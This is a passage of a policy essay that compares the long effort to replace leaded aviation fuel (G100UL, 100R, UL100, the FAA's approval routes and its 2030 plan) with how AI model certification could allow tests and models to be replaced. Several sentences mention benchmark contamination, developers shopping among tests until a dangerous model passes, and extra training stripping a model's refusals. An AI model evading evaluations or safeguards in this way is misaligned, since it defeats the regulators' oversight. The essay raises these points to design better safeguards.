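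Standards committees were also working on the problem. A columnist for General Aviation News (2026) recalls an ASTM representative predicting at a meeting in the late 1990s that a new specification would take five or six years. The columnist pointed out that an earlier one, for an 82-octane fuel, had taken about 17. More than 25 years later, the columnist writes, the work continues because the committee has to consider every aircraft ever made and almost any blend of ingredients.

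In 2012, an FAA advisory committee of manufacturers, fuel producers, aircraft owners' groups and government agencies recommended a joint testing programme. The FAA set up the Piston Aviation Fuels Initiative (PAFI) in 2014. PAFI tried several fuel chemistries and concluded that no feasible unleaded fuel would both meet the 100LL specification and satisfy every engine. The FAA has now determined that a drop-in replacement is not feasible, so replacing 100LL will mean changing the approvals of the whole fleet.

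In February 2022, the FAA and industry groups formed a wider partnership called EAGLE, short for Eliminate Aviation Gasoline Lead Emissions. It covers supply and regulation as well as testing, and aims to end the use of leaded fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska.

### Two ways to approve a fuel

A fuel developer can seek a supplemental type certificate (STC) by showing that each engine and aircraft model still complies with the regulations when it uses the new fuel. The developer chooses whether to show this through tests, analysis or similarity to another model, and doesn't have to prove that the fuel performs as well as 100LL. If the FAA accepts the evidence, it can put many models on a single approved list. An owner then usually has to buy the STC from the developer.

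The developer also needs a specification for the fuel. It can use a consensus standard, or write its own if the FAA finds that the developer's specification controls the fuel's properties, performance and quality equally well. The developer keeps ownership of the test data. The FAA does not review whether the fuel will damage the trucks, hoses and storage tanks used to store and deliver it.

In 2018, Congress ordered the FAA to create another route, now called the Fleet Authorization. The FAA leads the testing through PAFI, with advice from aircraft and engine manufacturers, fuel producers and distributors. The tests cover engine performance, knock and durability, flight on the fuel, and materials from aircraft and the supply chain. The developer must also obtain a production specification from ASTM.

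Once both are complete, the FAA summarises its data in a report, decides which makes and models can safely use the fuel, and lists them in a public bulletin. A mechanic still has to check that an aircraft is eligible and make the alteration, but the owner doesn't need an STC. STCs apply only to type-certificated designs, while a Fleet Authorization can also include light-sport aircraft and give owners of experimental aircraft data to make their own decisions.

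The STC route leaves the method open, as Amendment 64 does. Fleet Authorization prescribes much more of the process, but that process resolves questions that distributors and manufacturers would otherwise have to investigate themselves.

Supporters of the STC route think EAGLE has treated it unfairly. Aviation Consumer's *High Octane Unleaded AvGas*, an opinionated magazine article, says EAGLE "openly discriminates" against it. The FAA's plan favours consensus specifications, but it also includes G100UL in the FAA-funded comparative tests.

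### The three candidates

Three high-octane unleaded fuels are on one or both of these routes. The table gives their status in the FAA's July 2026 plan.

| Fuel and developer | Route | Specification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL, General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) | STC | GAMI's own | Approved for all certified spark-ignition piston engines and nearly all airplanes; helicopter approval in progress |
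| 100R, Swift Fuels | STC and Fleet Authorization | ASTM production specification, 2025 | Approved for more than 1,000 engine models; Fleet Authorization expected in 2027 |
| UL100, LyondellBasell and VP Racing | Fleet Authorization | ASTM test specification, 2025 | Engine, materials and flight tests in progress; authorization expected in spring 2027 |

GAMI, a small engineering company, got the FAA's first approval for G100UL in July 2021 and the much broader one the following year.

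Swift has gained approval for its fuel, 100R, in stages. In September 2024, the FAA approved it for two versions of the Cessna 172, a common training airplane, with one engine model. *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes in July 2026, although a table in the agency's plan two weeks later still listed the expanded airplane approval as in progress. *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe* (Ryan, 2026) reports that European regulators extended their own approval in October.

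Swift has solved less of the problem than these numbers suggest. The FAA says that the approvals cover the same aircraft it had already approved for UL94, most of which did not need 100 octane. Evidence from more demanding engines is still to come. *Swift Plans Seven-Engine 100R Testing at FAA Technical Center* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in July, Swift planned to test 100R at the FAA's technical centre on seven engines, mainly higher-compression models.

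UL100, formerly UL100E, entered full-scale PAFI testing at the end of 2024. In January 2026, AOPA's *Another 100-octane unleaded fuel advances* said fleetwide approval could come that year. VP Racing expected testing to finish by September, according to AVweb's *PAFI UL100E Testing Targets 2026 Completion*. The FAA's July plan called for testing to end in autumn 2026 and authorization to follow in spring 2027. The developers were also seeking an ASTM production specification, without which the FAA cannot authorize the fuel.

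### Why so few airports sell G100UL

The oil trader Vitol began producing G100UL in Louisiana in April 2024, and Reid-Hillview Airport in San Jose began selling it that October. Total production has since passed a million gallons, or about two days of national demand for aviation gasoline. Vitol told the California court that it could supply any distributor in the state and that G100UL cost only slightly more than 100LL.

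Reports of damage soon followed. In June 2024, the airplane manufacturer Cirrus warned that G100UL could degrade the sealant in its fuel tanks. That December, a California mechanic reported that the fuel damaged paint in some circumstances. The mechanic had also soaked new O-rings made of nitrile, a synthetic rubber, in the fuel and found that they swelled beyond certified limits within five or six days. GAMI recommends replacing nitrile parts with silicone or fluoropolymer ones. Pilots told the court about leaks, stains and bubbled paint, but GAMI denied that its fuel had caused them.

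These reports don't show how often G100UL causes damage, because nobody has counted similar faults in comparable airplanes on 100LL. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, made a more useful comparison by flying a 1966 twin-engine Beechcraft Baron for 200 hours with G100UL in one engine and leaded fuel in the other. AOPA's *California judge appears reluctant to force unleaded fuel* reports small leaks on both sides, with more on the G100UL side, but AOPA could not establish the cause. The leaks on the leaded side suggest that age was partly responsible, and a test of one old airplane can't show how often G100UL would cause damage across the fleet.

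The FAA has also struggled to identify causes, because a tank's condition and how its sealant was applied may matter as much as the fuel. In March 2025, the agency asked users to report their experiences. According to Phelps, in *FAA Asks For User Input On High-Octane Unleaded Fuel*, an FAA official said the reports would help the agency separate fuel problems from unrelated mechanical ones.

A consensus standard does not prevent such surprises. UL94 has an ASTM specification, but in October 2023 the University of North Dakota reported that valve seats were wearing down in its Lycoming engines. Lycoming later said that UL94 might contribute to the wear under certain conditions. Aviation Consumer has also asked whether ETBE, an ingredient of 100R, will damage rubber parts. Any new fuel will probably reveal some weaknesses in airplanes that have run on 100LL for decades.

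Owners also hesitate because the companies that built their aircraft have mostly refused to endorse G100UL. Piper does not authorise it in any of its airplanes, and the engine makers Lycoming and Continental have not approved it either. Piper told the court that it could not judge the fuel's safety without an ASTM standard and supporting data from GAMI. Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft airplanes, said it had not had the chance to test the fuel comprehensively. The court noted that manufacturers had said the fuel would void warranties. An owner with the FAA's permission to use G100UL could therefore still have to pay for repairs that a warranty would have covered.

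GAMI chose not to seek an ASTM specification, and it shares some technical information only under a confidentiality agreement. The court said this could be a "rational business choice", since a small company has reasons to protect its formula. But it found that GAMI's secrecy had made it harder for the industry to agree that the fuel was safe.

Distributors rely on ASTM specifications too. NATA (2026), the trade association for aviation businesses, says that refiners, distributors, airports and manufacturers will use these specifications to decide which unleaded fuels to adopt. Some sellers have limited choice. San Mateo County, for example, requires businesses that sell fuel at its airports to meet named ASTM standards, none of which covers G100UL.

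This caution comes from the fear of lawsuits. If an engine fails after an owner switches fuels, the owner might sue the seller, the distributor, the engine manufacturer or all of them. The FAA says most fuel sellers' liability insurance covers the cost of the fuel but not the consequences of an accident. The 2012 advisory committee asked for a way to limit manufacturers' liability when a new fuel changes their designs. Fourteen years later, the FAA's plan still lists liability as an unresolved risk and leaves affected companies to sort it out.

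### Mixing and price

Pilots often top up a partly full tank, so a new fuel has to mix safely with whatever is already there. The developer of each of the three fuels has, or is seeking, approval for mixing it with 100LL. Mixing the new fuels with each other is a harder problem. The National Academies reported, from information gathered by early 2025, that GAMI accepted mixing G100UL with Swift's fuels in suitably approved aircraft, but Swift advised against it. By July 2026, the FAA said no developer supported mixing the new fuels with each other.

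If the new unleaded fuels remain unapproved for mixing with each other, a pilot who leaves home with half a tank of G100UL could land at an airport that sells only 100R and be unable to refuel. Different regions might settle on different fuels, and large airports might have to stock several. The FAA is testing equal blends of the candidates to find out whether they are actually incompatible or their developers are just being cautious. Until it has the results, an airport that chooses a fuel risks choosing the wrong one.

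Unleaded fuel has also tended to cost more. At airports that sold both in July 2024, UL94 cost an average of $0.68 a gallon more than 100LL, even though some airports subsidised it. At one Colorado airport, UL94 made up about 21% of the aviation gasoline sold in the year to October 2024, according to the National Academies' *Transitioning to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). Walsh's *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (2026) reports that Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years despite offering an unleaded alternative. Some people who bought leaded fuel there had engines that needed 100LL, but others may have had no reason to pay more for unleaded, since the cleaner air benefits the people who live near the airport.

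### A deadline for lead and a guarantee for 100LL

Regulators could change that incentive. In October 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency took the first step by finding that lead from piston aircraft contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. By law, the FAA must now set fuel standards that control or eliminate those lead emissions. This is new for the FAA, which has historically approved fuels for particular aircraft without regulating the fuels themselves.

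In 2024, Congress told the FAA to work towards eliminating leaded aviation gasoline by the end of 2030. The same law prevents many airports from phasing out 100LL early. An airport that has accepted federal grants and had 100LL available at any time in 2022 may not restrict its sale until the end of 2030 or until an unleaded replacement is available there, whichever comes first. The FAA must have authorised the replacement for nearly all piston aircraft and engines, and the fuel must meet an industry consensus standard or another standard that the FAA considers suitable. Airports that violate the rule can be fined up to $5,000 a day.

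Congress had a good safety reason for this. If an airport switched too soon, some pilots might put the wrong fuel in their airplanes or run short of the right one. But an airport with one tank now has to keep 100LL in it, which makes it harder for a new fuel to build up a record of safe use. In March 2025, the FAA ruled that Santa Clara County had unlawfully prohibited leaded fuel sales at its two airports, according to *The Rush to Discontinue the Use of Leaded Aviation Fuel*.

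California's own ban on leaded aviation gasoline starts on January 1, 2031. The Center for Environmental Health, an advocacy group, tried to end the fuel's use at some airports sooner. In 2011, it sued fuel sellers and distributors under a state law on toxic chemicals. A 2014 settlement covering 24 airports required the companies to sell the lowest-lead aviation gasoline that was "approved for aviation use" and commercially available. In January 2025, the group asked the Alameda County court to make 17 of them sell G100UL.

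The dispute was largely about what counts as approval. The group argued that the FAA's STC was enough. The companies replied that "approval" in the settlement meant approval for general use. According to AVweb's *California Fuel Distributors File Unleaded Fuel Court Defense*, they also argued that selling only G100UL would ground many aircraft. A manufacturers' association told the court that the STC excluded helicopters, light-sport aircraft and experimental aircraft, which made up about 17% of the fleet. GAMI said that the STC excluded less than 3%.

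On May 30, 2025, the court sided with the companies. It held that a fuel was not "approved" until the FAA had approved it for every type of aircraft in the fleet, and not commercially available until the industry generally agreed that it was safe. It gave particular weight to helicopters, which are about 1.5% of the fleet but important for police and emergency work. An airport with one tank could not switch to G100UL without turning helicopters away.

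The court found only that the industry's concerns about G100UL needed investigation, not that the fuel had damaged any airplane. It called the motion premature and left the group free to try again. This was a reasonable reading of a settlement written with the whole fleet in mind, but it would be a problematic general test for new technology, because if approval depends on agreement among existing manufacturers, they can block a product by declining to evaluate it. The group made a similar objection, arguing that manufacturers might have financial reasons to oppose the fuel. The court answered that GAMI and Vitol had financial interests too, and that the opposition came from competing manufacturers, trade associations and some pilots.

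### The plan for 2030

The FAA's plan has four phases. The agency expects to finish approving and comparing fuels by spring 2027. Airports and pilots would then gain experience with the new fuels until mid-to-late 2028, while 100LL stayed on sale. The country outside Alaska would switch by the end of 2030, and Alaska would follow by the end of 2032. Alaska gets more time because many communities there depend on piston aircraft and typically receive fuel once a year. *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas* (Ryan, 2026) reports that GAO was asking Alaskan pilots about costs and supplies in November.

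This schedule has little slack. The FAA says a producer may need more than 24 months to start making a fuel on a large scale, so producers would have to commit by about the end of 2028. The supply chain also holds 9 to 18 months of 100LL, so refiners would have to start winding down production between mid-2029 and spring 2030 for it to be used up by the deadline. *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's deputy administrator has called the schedule aggressive.

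The FAA also intends to let the market choose the fuel or fuels, and it doesn't think airports should have to buy extra tanks just for the transition. Both principles are sensible, but together they mean that nobody is responsible for making the industry settle on compatible fuels. AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework* says the FAA's plan is not a prescriptive list of actions. The FAA has put off detailed planning for the national switch until it knows whether the fuels can mix and which aircraft need modification, and it promises a second version of the plan in late 2027.

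Delay is also risky because a single company supplies the US market with tetraethyl lead, and it has indicated that it will eventually stop. The FAA worries that the only other sources might be in countries such as China. If the supply ended before a replacement was widely available, the owners who most needed 100LL would have no suitable fuel for their aircraft.

The FAA accepts that it will need a regulation to eliminate 100LL and expects to begin writing one after the first phase. It is considering whether to recognise only fuels that meet a consensus standard. If it does, GAMI would need the kind of specification it chose not to seek for G100UL, which the FAA approved without one. The FAA thinks all three developers would have time to comply.

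### How much of the delay came from the rules

Prescriptive rules caused some of the delay. Type certificates name approved fuels, so even an engine that would run well on a new fuel needs new approval to use it. The 100LL specification excludes every unleaded fuel by definition, and the 2024 law protects 100LL at airports that might otherwise have replaced it.

But the certificates don't seem to have been the main obstacle, because sales of G100UL didn't grow quickly after the FAA approved it for nearly every certified airplane in 2022. The remaining paperwork is tedious but manageable. If each alteration took a mechanic two hours (an invented figure), the whole active fleet would need 350,000 hours, or a year's work for about 175 mechanics. The protection of 100LL can't explain the delay before 2024 either, because Congress only passed it that year.

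Chemistry was probably the bigger obstacle before 2021. Researchers could test experimental fuels without certifying them for the fleet, and after hundreds of attempts they still had no drop-in replacement. The 2012 committee thought the industry would likely have switched to such a fuel as soon as one became available. However, the FAA later approved G100UL for every certified spark-ignition engine, which suggests that the search for a fuel matching the 100LL specification may have been too narrow. The agency's handling of applications may also have caused delays. O'Connor and Bertorelli report in *GAMI Unleaded Avgas Approved For GA Piston Fleet (Updated)* that GAMI's co-founder George Braly credited AOPA's Mark Baker with pushing the FAA to remove barriers to the wider approval.

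Since 2022, the main obstacles to replacing leaded fuel have been liability, installed equipment and a lack of shared evidence. The STC route contributed to the lack of shared evidence by letting GAMI satisfy the FAA with private data and its own specification. Manufacturers and distributors also had to trust the fuel, and many wanted evidence they could examine. A stricter requirement to publish test results might have delayed G100UL's approval but put it in more airplanes by now. An AI developer that kept the evidence for a new safeguard confidential could have similar trouble getting others to trust it.

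A consensus standard is not enough to make a fuel widely available. UL94 has one, but only 36 airports sold it in early 2025, because it can't serve the high-performance fleet and often costs more. Swift's 100R has a higher octane rating, an ASTM specification and a growing list of approvals. If it spreads much faster than G100UL, GAMI's decision to keep its data private will look like an important mistake. If it doesn't, the reasons are probably tanks, prices and fear of lawsuits, which a more flexible certification rule would do little to change.

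## How AI certification could let methods and models be replaced

Lawmakers can still keep AI certification from creating the kind of dependence that built up around leaded fuel, because they can choose what a certificate specifies and how easily a regulator can change it.

### What could become fixed

A certificate could require a model to pass a specific benchmark or to be trained by a specific method. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. A law could also specify a particular safeguard or compute figure.

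A certified model can become hard to replace even if no rule requires keeping it. Suppose a hospital builds a note-taking tool on one model and tests it thoroughly. A newer model may be safer, but it words its answers differently, so the hospital has to test everything again. If hundreds of businesses are in the same position, they will press the regulator to keep the old model in service.

### How quickly a named test can age

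ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored below 1%. The later scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
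|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Below 1% |
| July 9 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 17 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The games don't test for dangerous capabilities, but a test that does could become outdated just as fast. The foundation had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even when they solved a game. Instead, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

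The two highest scores came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models that preserved a model's hidden reasoning between turns. On the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting, 54.8% at high effort and 38.6% at medium. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50%, GPT-6 Astra would have needed them when tested at high effort but not at medium.

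Developers and testers can disagree about which setup is fair. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 when run with a newer interface and two additional settings. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, replied that general settings open to every customer were acceptable but setups built for the benchmark were not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That rule is sensible for comparing products, but a test for dangerous abilities should be less restrictive, because an attacker can build whatever setup works best.

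Private questions did not fully protect the earlier versions of the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number codes for colours in its reasoning, though the prompt never mentioned them. It concludes that designers will need to make their private questions unlike anything they publish. A regulator would have to keep doing this, so a law should name the ability to be tested and leave the choice of test to someone who can change it.

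### Letting new methods in

An alternative-means clause, like those in Part 23 and the EU AI Act, lets an applicant prove compliance with its own method instead of the listed one. The regulator has to spend time reviewing that method, and the clause fails if the review is so slow or unpredictable that everyone uses the listed method anyway.

Such a clause could be more useful if companies other than the model's developer could apply under it. GAMI used an STC to get its fuel, G100UL, approved for airplanes that other companies had built. Similarly, a firm that makes safety filters could apply to fit one to several developers' models. The law would then have to specify who is responsible if the filter and the model fail together, since unsettled liability has done much to keep airports from stocking G100UL.

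Under dated acceptance, a regulator approves one edition of a standard and reviews the next before anyone can rely on it. The regulator can also change its conditions for accepting the same edition. In May 2025, the FAA accepted the 2020 edition of a guide to calculating an airplane's electrical load, with no changes specific to that guide. In November 2026, it accepted the same edition only with several changes. It replaced every "should" with "must", added data on lithium-ion batteries, and removed an instruction to treat night flying as the worst case.

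Dated acceptance requires constant review. The shortest gap between the FAA's lists of accepted standards, the one after its May 2024 notice, was almost a year. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about half that time. An AI regulator would need the power to withdraw a test within days and a reserve test ready to replace it.

Parallel approval routes prevent one slow body from holding up every new method. An AI regulator could accept a developer's own evidence on one route and run shared tests for all developers on another. The two routes would need separate staff and procedures, and buyers might trust only one, as many fuel buyers have. The FAA's remedy is to put all three unleaded fuels through the same comparison tests, whichever route they took, and report the results to help buyers choose.

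An AI regulator should copy the comparison but publish less of the data. A developer can train a model on published questions, and an attacker can reuse a published workaround, whereas a fuel performs the same after its maker reads the test report. The regulator could publish scores, error rates and the number of failed attempts, and show the questions only to other evaluators. The drawback is that outsiders would find the scores harder to check.

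### When an updated model needs a new certificate

Developers update their models often, so a certification law must specify when an update becomes a new product. The FAA (2000) faced the same problem with aircraft, and rewrote its rules on modified designs because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new products and more repeatedly modified versions of approved ones.

The result, known as the changed-product rule, sorts major changes by how much of the original approval still applies:

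- A substantial change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole design. The manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.
- A significant change alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or undermines the assumptions behind its certification. The manufacturer keeps the certificate, but the change and every area it affects must normally meet the latest requirements.
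- A change that is not significant may meet older requirements, usually going back no further than those in the original certificate.

eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* lists exceptions to the rule. Even a significant change can follow older requirements if the FAA finds that the latest ones would add little safety or be impractical. Most changes to the lightest airplanes can also stay under the original rules.

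An FAA advisory committee's report, *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), gives the example of a helicopter whose manufacturer replaces a three-bladed main rotor with a four-bladed one and installs a system that monitors vibration. The monitoring system is not a significant change, but the rotor is, because the loads and vibration frequencies assumed in the original certification no longer apply. The manufacturer must then trace the rotor's effects into areas such as the autopilot software, the flight manual and the maintenance instructions.

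Asking whether the assumptions behind the old certificate still hold would work well for deciding when a changed AI system needs a new one. Suppose a developer has a model certified as a chatbot and later lets it operate a web browser. The weights may be identical, but the evaluators assumed that a person would read each answer before anyone acted on it, and that assumption no longer holds. A correction to the way the model writes dates would probably leave every assumption intact. A model trained from scratch would need a new certificate even if the developer kept the old name.

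A single number is a poor substitute for this judgement. The advisory committee's earlier report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), considered requiring a new certificate once thrust or weight had increased by a set amount. It accepted that this would be simple and consistent, but found that it would not reliably show how much of the design needed re-examination and might discourage safety upgrades. The Piper Cub, a light airplane, gained 188% in thrust under one type certificate. The committee was dominated by manufacturers, who had an interest in avoiding new certificates, but a group of aviation authorities it quoted also treated such numbers as only an indication.

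Additional training compute would be an equally poor trigger for recertifying an AI model. A short run of extra training could remove the model's refusals, while a much longer one might only improve its Icelandic.

Small updates can also add up. If a regulator required a new test only when an update raised a dangerous-capability score by more than five points, ten updates of four points each would raise it by 40 points without triggering a new test. Under the eCFR text, the FAA avoids this by considering each change together with all relevant earlier changes.

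The changed-product rule takes a lot of work to apply, and it gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old design and describe each change as small. Boeing based the 737 MAX on an old design and did not flag an important change. An AI developer might likewise keep patching an old model because submitting a better one would require a full review. A regulator could weaken that incentive by prioritizing updates that fix safety problems.

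Performance-based rules set broad objectives, which don't show how a particular design met them. The 2026 FAA committee report suggests that certificates list the detailed standard used for each area that a change affects. Similarly, an AI certificate should list the edition of every test the model passed. If a test later proved faulty, the regulator could find all the models certified using it.

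### Expiry, incident reports and end dates

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to consider a time limit after which nobody could amend a type certificate. The research organisation MITRE assessed the idea for the agency and recommended against it. Aviation authorities from the United States, Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan reached a similar conclusion in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). They proposed deciding separately for each new safety requirement whether to set a date after which manufacturers could no longer use the older version. The new requirement could apply to future design changes, newly built aircraft or aircraft already in service.

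The case for expiry is stronger in AI, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. But renewing every certificate each year would be expensive. If developers released 20 models a year and kept each in service for three years, the regulator would have 40 renewals a year on top of 20 new applications. Busy officials might approve renewals automatically, or extend a risky model's certificate because too many businesses relied on the model. Putting expiry dates on the tests would cost less, since the regulator would re-examine existing models only when a new test had exposed a weakness in the old test.

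Incident reports let a regulator act before an expiry date arrives. California and New York already require them for serious AI incidents. In aviation, the eCFR also requires a remedy after an airworthiness directive. If the FAA finds a design change necessary and asks for it, the certificate holder must submit one and make the approved change available to operators. Reporting takes time, and a company may classify an embarrassing event as minor. Officials can also miss a pattern if reports name only the model, since they might not notice that five faulty models had all passed the same faulty test.

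A fixed end date is useful when everyone knows a method is inferior but nobody wants to be the first to abandon it, but it needs funding. Congress set a 2030 target for phasing out leaded aviation fuel, yet the FAA still lists the cost to aircraft owners among its main unanswered questions. A deadline with no budget and no proven replacement is easy to postpone. An AI regulator could use application fees to run the old and new tests side by side and to help small developers switch.

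Congress also protected the supply of 100LL until a replacement was available. Similar protection for an existing AI model might suit a hospital that needs time to test a new one, but it would be dangerous to keep relying on a safeguard that attackers had learned to defeat.

### One requirement through a full cycle

This example is an illustration, with invented names, dates and results.

A law could set the objective as a limit on how much a model, in the form in which people can obtain it, helps novices with a set of tasks that stand in for making a biological agent. Novices using the model would have to have a success rate less than 10 percentage points higher than novices with only the internet. Evaluators would test a hosted model with its safeguards on. They would test a model with downloadable weights with its safeguards off, because users can remove them.

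In January 2028, the regulator accepts its first method, Method 1, for two years. A thousand novices attempt the tasks, and half of the novices question the model through a chat window. The model passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase in success rate is below 10 percentage points. Three models pass: Alder, Birch and Cedar. Birch raises the success rate by 3 points, with an upper limit of about 8. Each certificate records that the model passed under Method 1.

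In August, university researchers connect Birch to laboratory software and find that it corrects novices' mistakes as they work. Method 1 includes no test for this. The regulator uses its certificates to identify the three affected models the same day. It stops accepting Method 1 for new applications and orders the developers of Alder and Birch, which are both hosted, to block connections to laboratory software within three days.

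As a replacement, a developer proposes an automated test that takes a day, and a government institute proposes a slower trial in which novices can use laboratory software. The regulator tries both on a model that researchers have trained to give dangerous help. The automated test misses the problem. In November, the regulator accepts the institute's trial as Method 2 and publishes its reasons.

**The models already certified.** The regulator tests all three again, with connections to laboratory software allowed.

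| Model | How people obtain it | Increase under Method 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Hosted | 2 points, upper limit about 7 | The regulator lifts the block |
| Birch | Hosted, with many business customers | 12 points, upper limit about 17 | It stays in service with the block, and its developer starts work on a safer version |
| Cedar | Downloadable weights | 12 points, upper limit about 17 | Its developer must stop distributing it, but existing copies remain |

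Birch's developer submits the new version the following spring. The change is significant, so the new version has to pass Method 2. The old version stays available for another six months, with the block still in place, while customers check that their products work with the new one.

The regulator has no comparable remedy for Cedar. It can ask websites to remove the files and warn companies that sell synthetic DNA, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it. The regulator could reasonably respond by setting a stricter limit for models with downloadable weights and testing them with a wider range of tools before release.

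### Where the comparison with fuel fails

Birch is much easier to change than 100LL. A developer can alter a hosted model for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while replacing 100LL means changing the approvals of a whole fleet, one aircraft at a time. A developer can also run two versions of a model side by side if it pays for the computing power, whereas an airport with one tank can't sell two fuels.

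Cedar is harder to replace than 100LL leaded fuel. Airports will eventually use up their remaining 100LL once refiners stop making it, but copies of a model do not run out.

The comparison holds best for customers, because businesses design products around a particular model's behavior much as engineers designed engines around leaded fuel. A new model can score higher on every test and still break a product by refusing a request that the old one accepted. Advance notice and a period when both models are available would help, but customers would still be using the old model with its faults during that period. The length of the overlap should therefore depend on the fault. Six months may be reasonable while a reliable block is in place, but if a safeguard has stopped working, there may be no time for an overlap.

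### Keeping weaker methods out

Rules that make it easy to introduce a better method can also make it easy to introduce a worse one. A developer whose model fails one accepted test has an incentive to try another, and a dangerous model may eventually pass by luck, as it could by retaking a single test. The regulator could require developers to register their choice of test before running it and to report every result.

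An AI regulator could also rank the methods it accepts, as the FAA does for airplane parts made of composite materials such as carbon fibre. A manufacturer must normally show that the part would stay strong enough after damage. It may rely on a fixed service life instead only if it shows that this is impractical for that part. An AI regulator could likewise accept an automated test only where a trial with people was impossible.

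A new method deserves the closest scrutiny when it passes models that the old one failed. Its sponsor should have to explain why the old method was wrong to fail them, using cases where evaluators already know the answer. This requirement will slow down some real improvements, because an old test can be too strict, as airliner reliability standards were for small airplanes. A regulator should therefore give the sponsor a real chance to prove that the old test was too strict.

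## What happened to safety and innovation

Supporters of the small-airplane reform described its aim as "twice the safety at half the cost." More than nine years after Amendment 64 took effect, there is too little evidence to say whether it has achieved either. The FAA's earlier experiment with industry standards, the light-sport category of 2004, has a much longer record, but researchers' several measurements of its safety range from about even with comparable airplanes to more than 15 times worse.

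### Too few Part 23 airplanes to count

GAO reported that, as of July 2020, the FAA was reviewing 11 applications for new type certificates under Amendment 64 and expected four more, but had not completed any. It had completed 11 other projects, all for supplemental type certificates (STCs). GAO recommended that the FAA start measuring the reform's effects on safety, cost and innovation. The FAA replied in March 2025, and GAO accepted the reply, although it contained little evidence on any of the three.

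The FAA said that very few Amendment 64 aircraft were in service and that it would probably be "quite some time" before it could compare their safety with that of older designs. A rough calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that 100 of these airplanes each fly 150 hours a year, and that older designs have one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. Under the 3/T rule, the new airplanes would have to fly 300,000 hours without a fatal accident, which would take 20 years, before anyone could be 95% confident that they were safer. Even if they were twice as safe, they would have only about a 22% chance of flying that long without a fatal accident.

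The FAA measured innovation by counting special conditions and exemptions, the workarounds that novel designs needed under the old rules, and reported that no Amendment 64 aircraft had received one. But Amendment 64's broad objectives leave few gaps for a special condition to fill, so the count would be close to zero even if no manufacturer tried anything new.

The count also leaves out aircraft that the FAA has moved out of Part 23. One company told GAO that Amendment 64 had let it seek approval sooner for an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, and that it would otherwise have applied in another country first. In 2022, the FAA decided to certify winged aircraft of this kind as a special class, with requirements set for each design. It took many of those requirements from Amendment 64, so the reform may still have helped.

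The FAA's evidence on cost was that approval times had fallen. GAO's summary does not give the times or compare them with those under the old rules. The first reviews were unusually slow, so approvals could have become faster every year and still take longer than they did under the old rules. A fair comparison would be difficult because a company modifying an older airplane can choose between Amendment 64 and the airplane's original rules. Companies with unusual projects, which tend to take longer, have the most reason to choose Amendment 64.

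Industry representatives and FAA staff gave GAO some examples of safer products. One company had won approval for electronic displays to replace old vacuum-driven instruments, which can fail in bad weather and leave a pilot unable to tell which way is up. These displays probably make flying safer, but the FAA had already approved similar ones from Dynon and Garmin in 2016, before the new rules took effect. The example therefore shows that useful products can be approved under Amendment 64, but it doesn't show that the old rules would have kept them out.

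### How light-sport aircraft reach the market

Before 2004, many Americans flew aircraft that were too heavy to count as ultralights, or that had two seats when the ultralight rules allowed one. Most met no design standard. The FAA's *Certification of Aircraft and Airmen for the Operation of Light-Sport Aircraft* (2004) gave these aircraft a legal category and opened it to new factory-built designs. A light-sport airplane could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, or 1,430 if it operated on water. It could have at most two seats and a top speed of 120 knots.

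The manufacturer signs a statement that each light-sport aircraft meets ASTM's standards. The FAA then issues an airworthiness certificate for that aircraft without reviewing or approving the design, so there is no type certificate. If a dangerous defect appears, the manufacturer must issue a safety directive telling owners what to do. When the FAA created the category, it said it did not intend to issue its own airworthiness directives for these aircraft, except on type-certificated parts such as some engines.

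Light-sport aircraft are better evidence about self-declaration than about performance-based rules. ASTM's standards are detailed, and the main difference from Part 23 is that nobody outside the manufacturer has to agree that a design meets them. The FAA relaxed the rules for pilots at the same time. A sport pilot needs at least 20 hours of training, compared with 40 for a private pilot, and most sport pilots do not need an FAA medical certificate.

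### Four estimates of the accident rate

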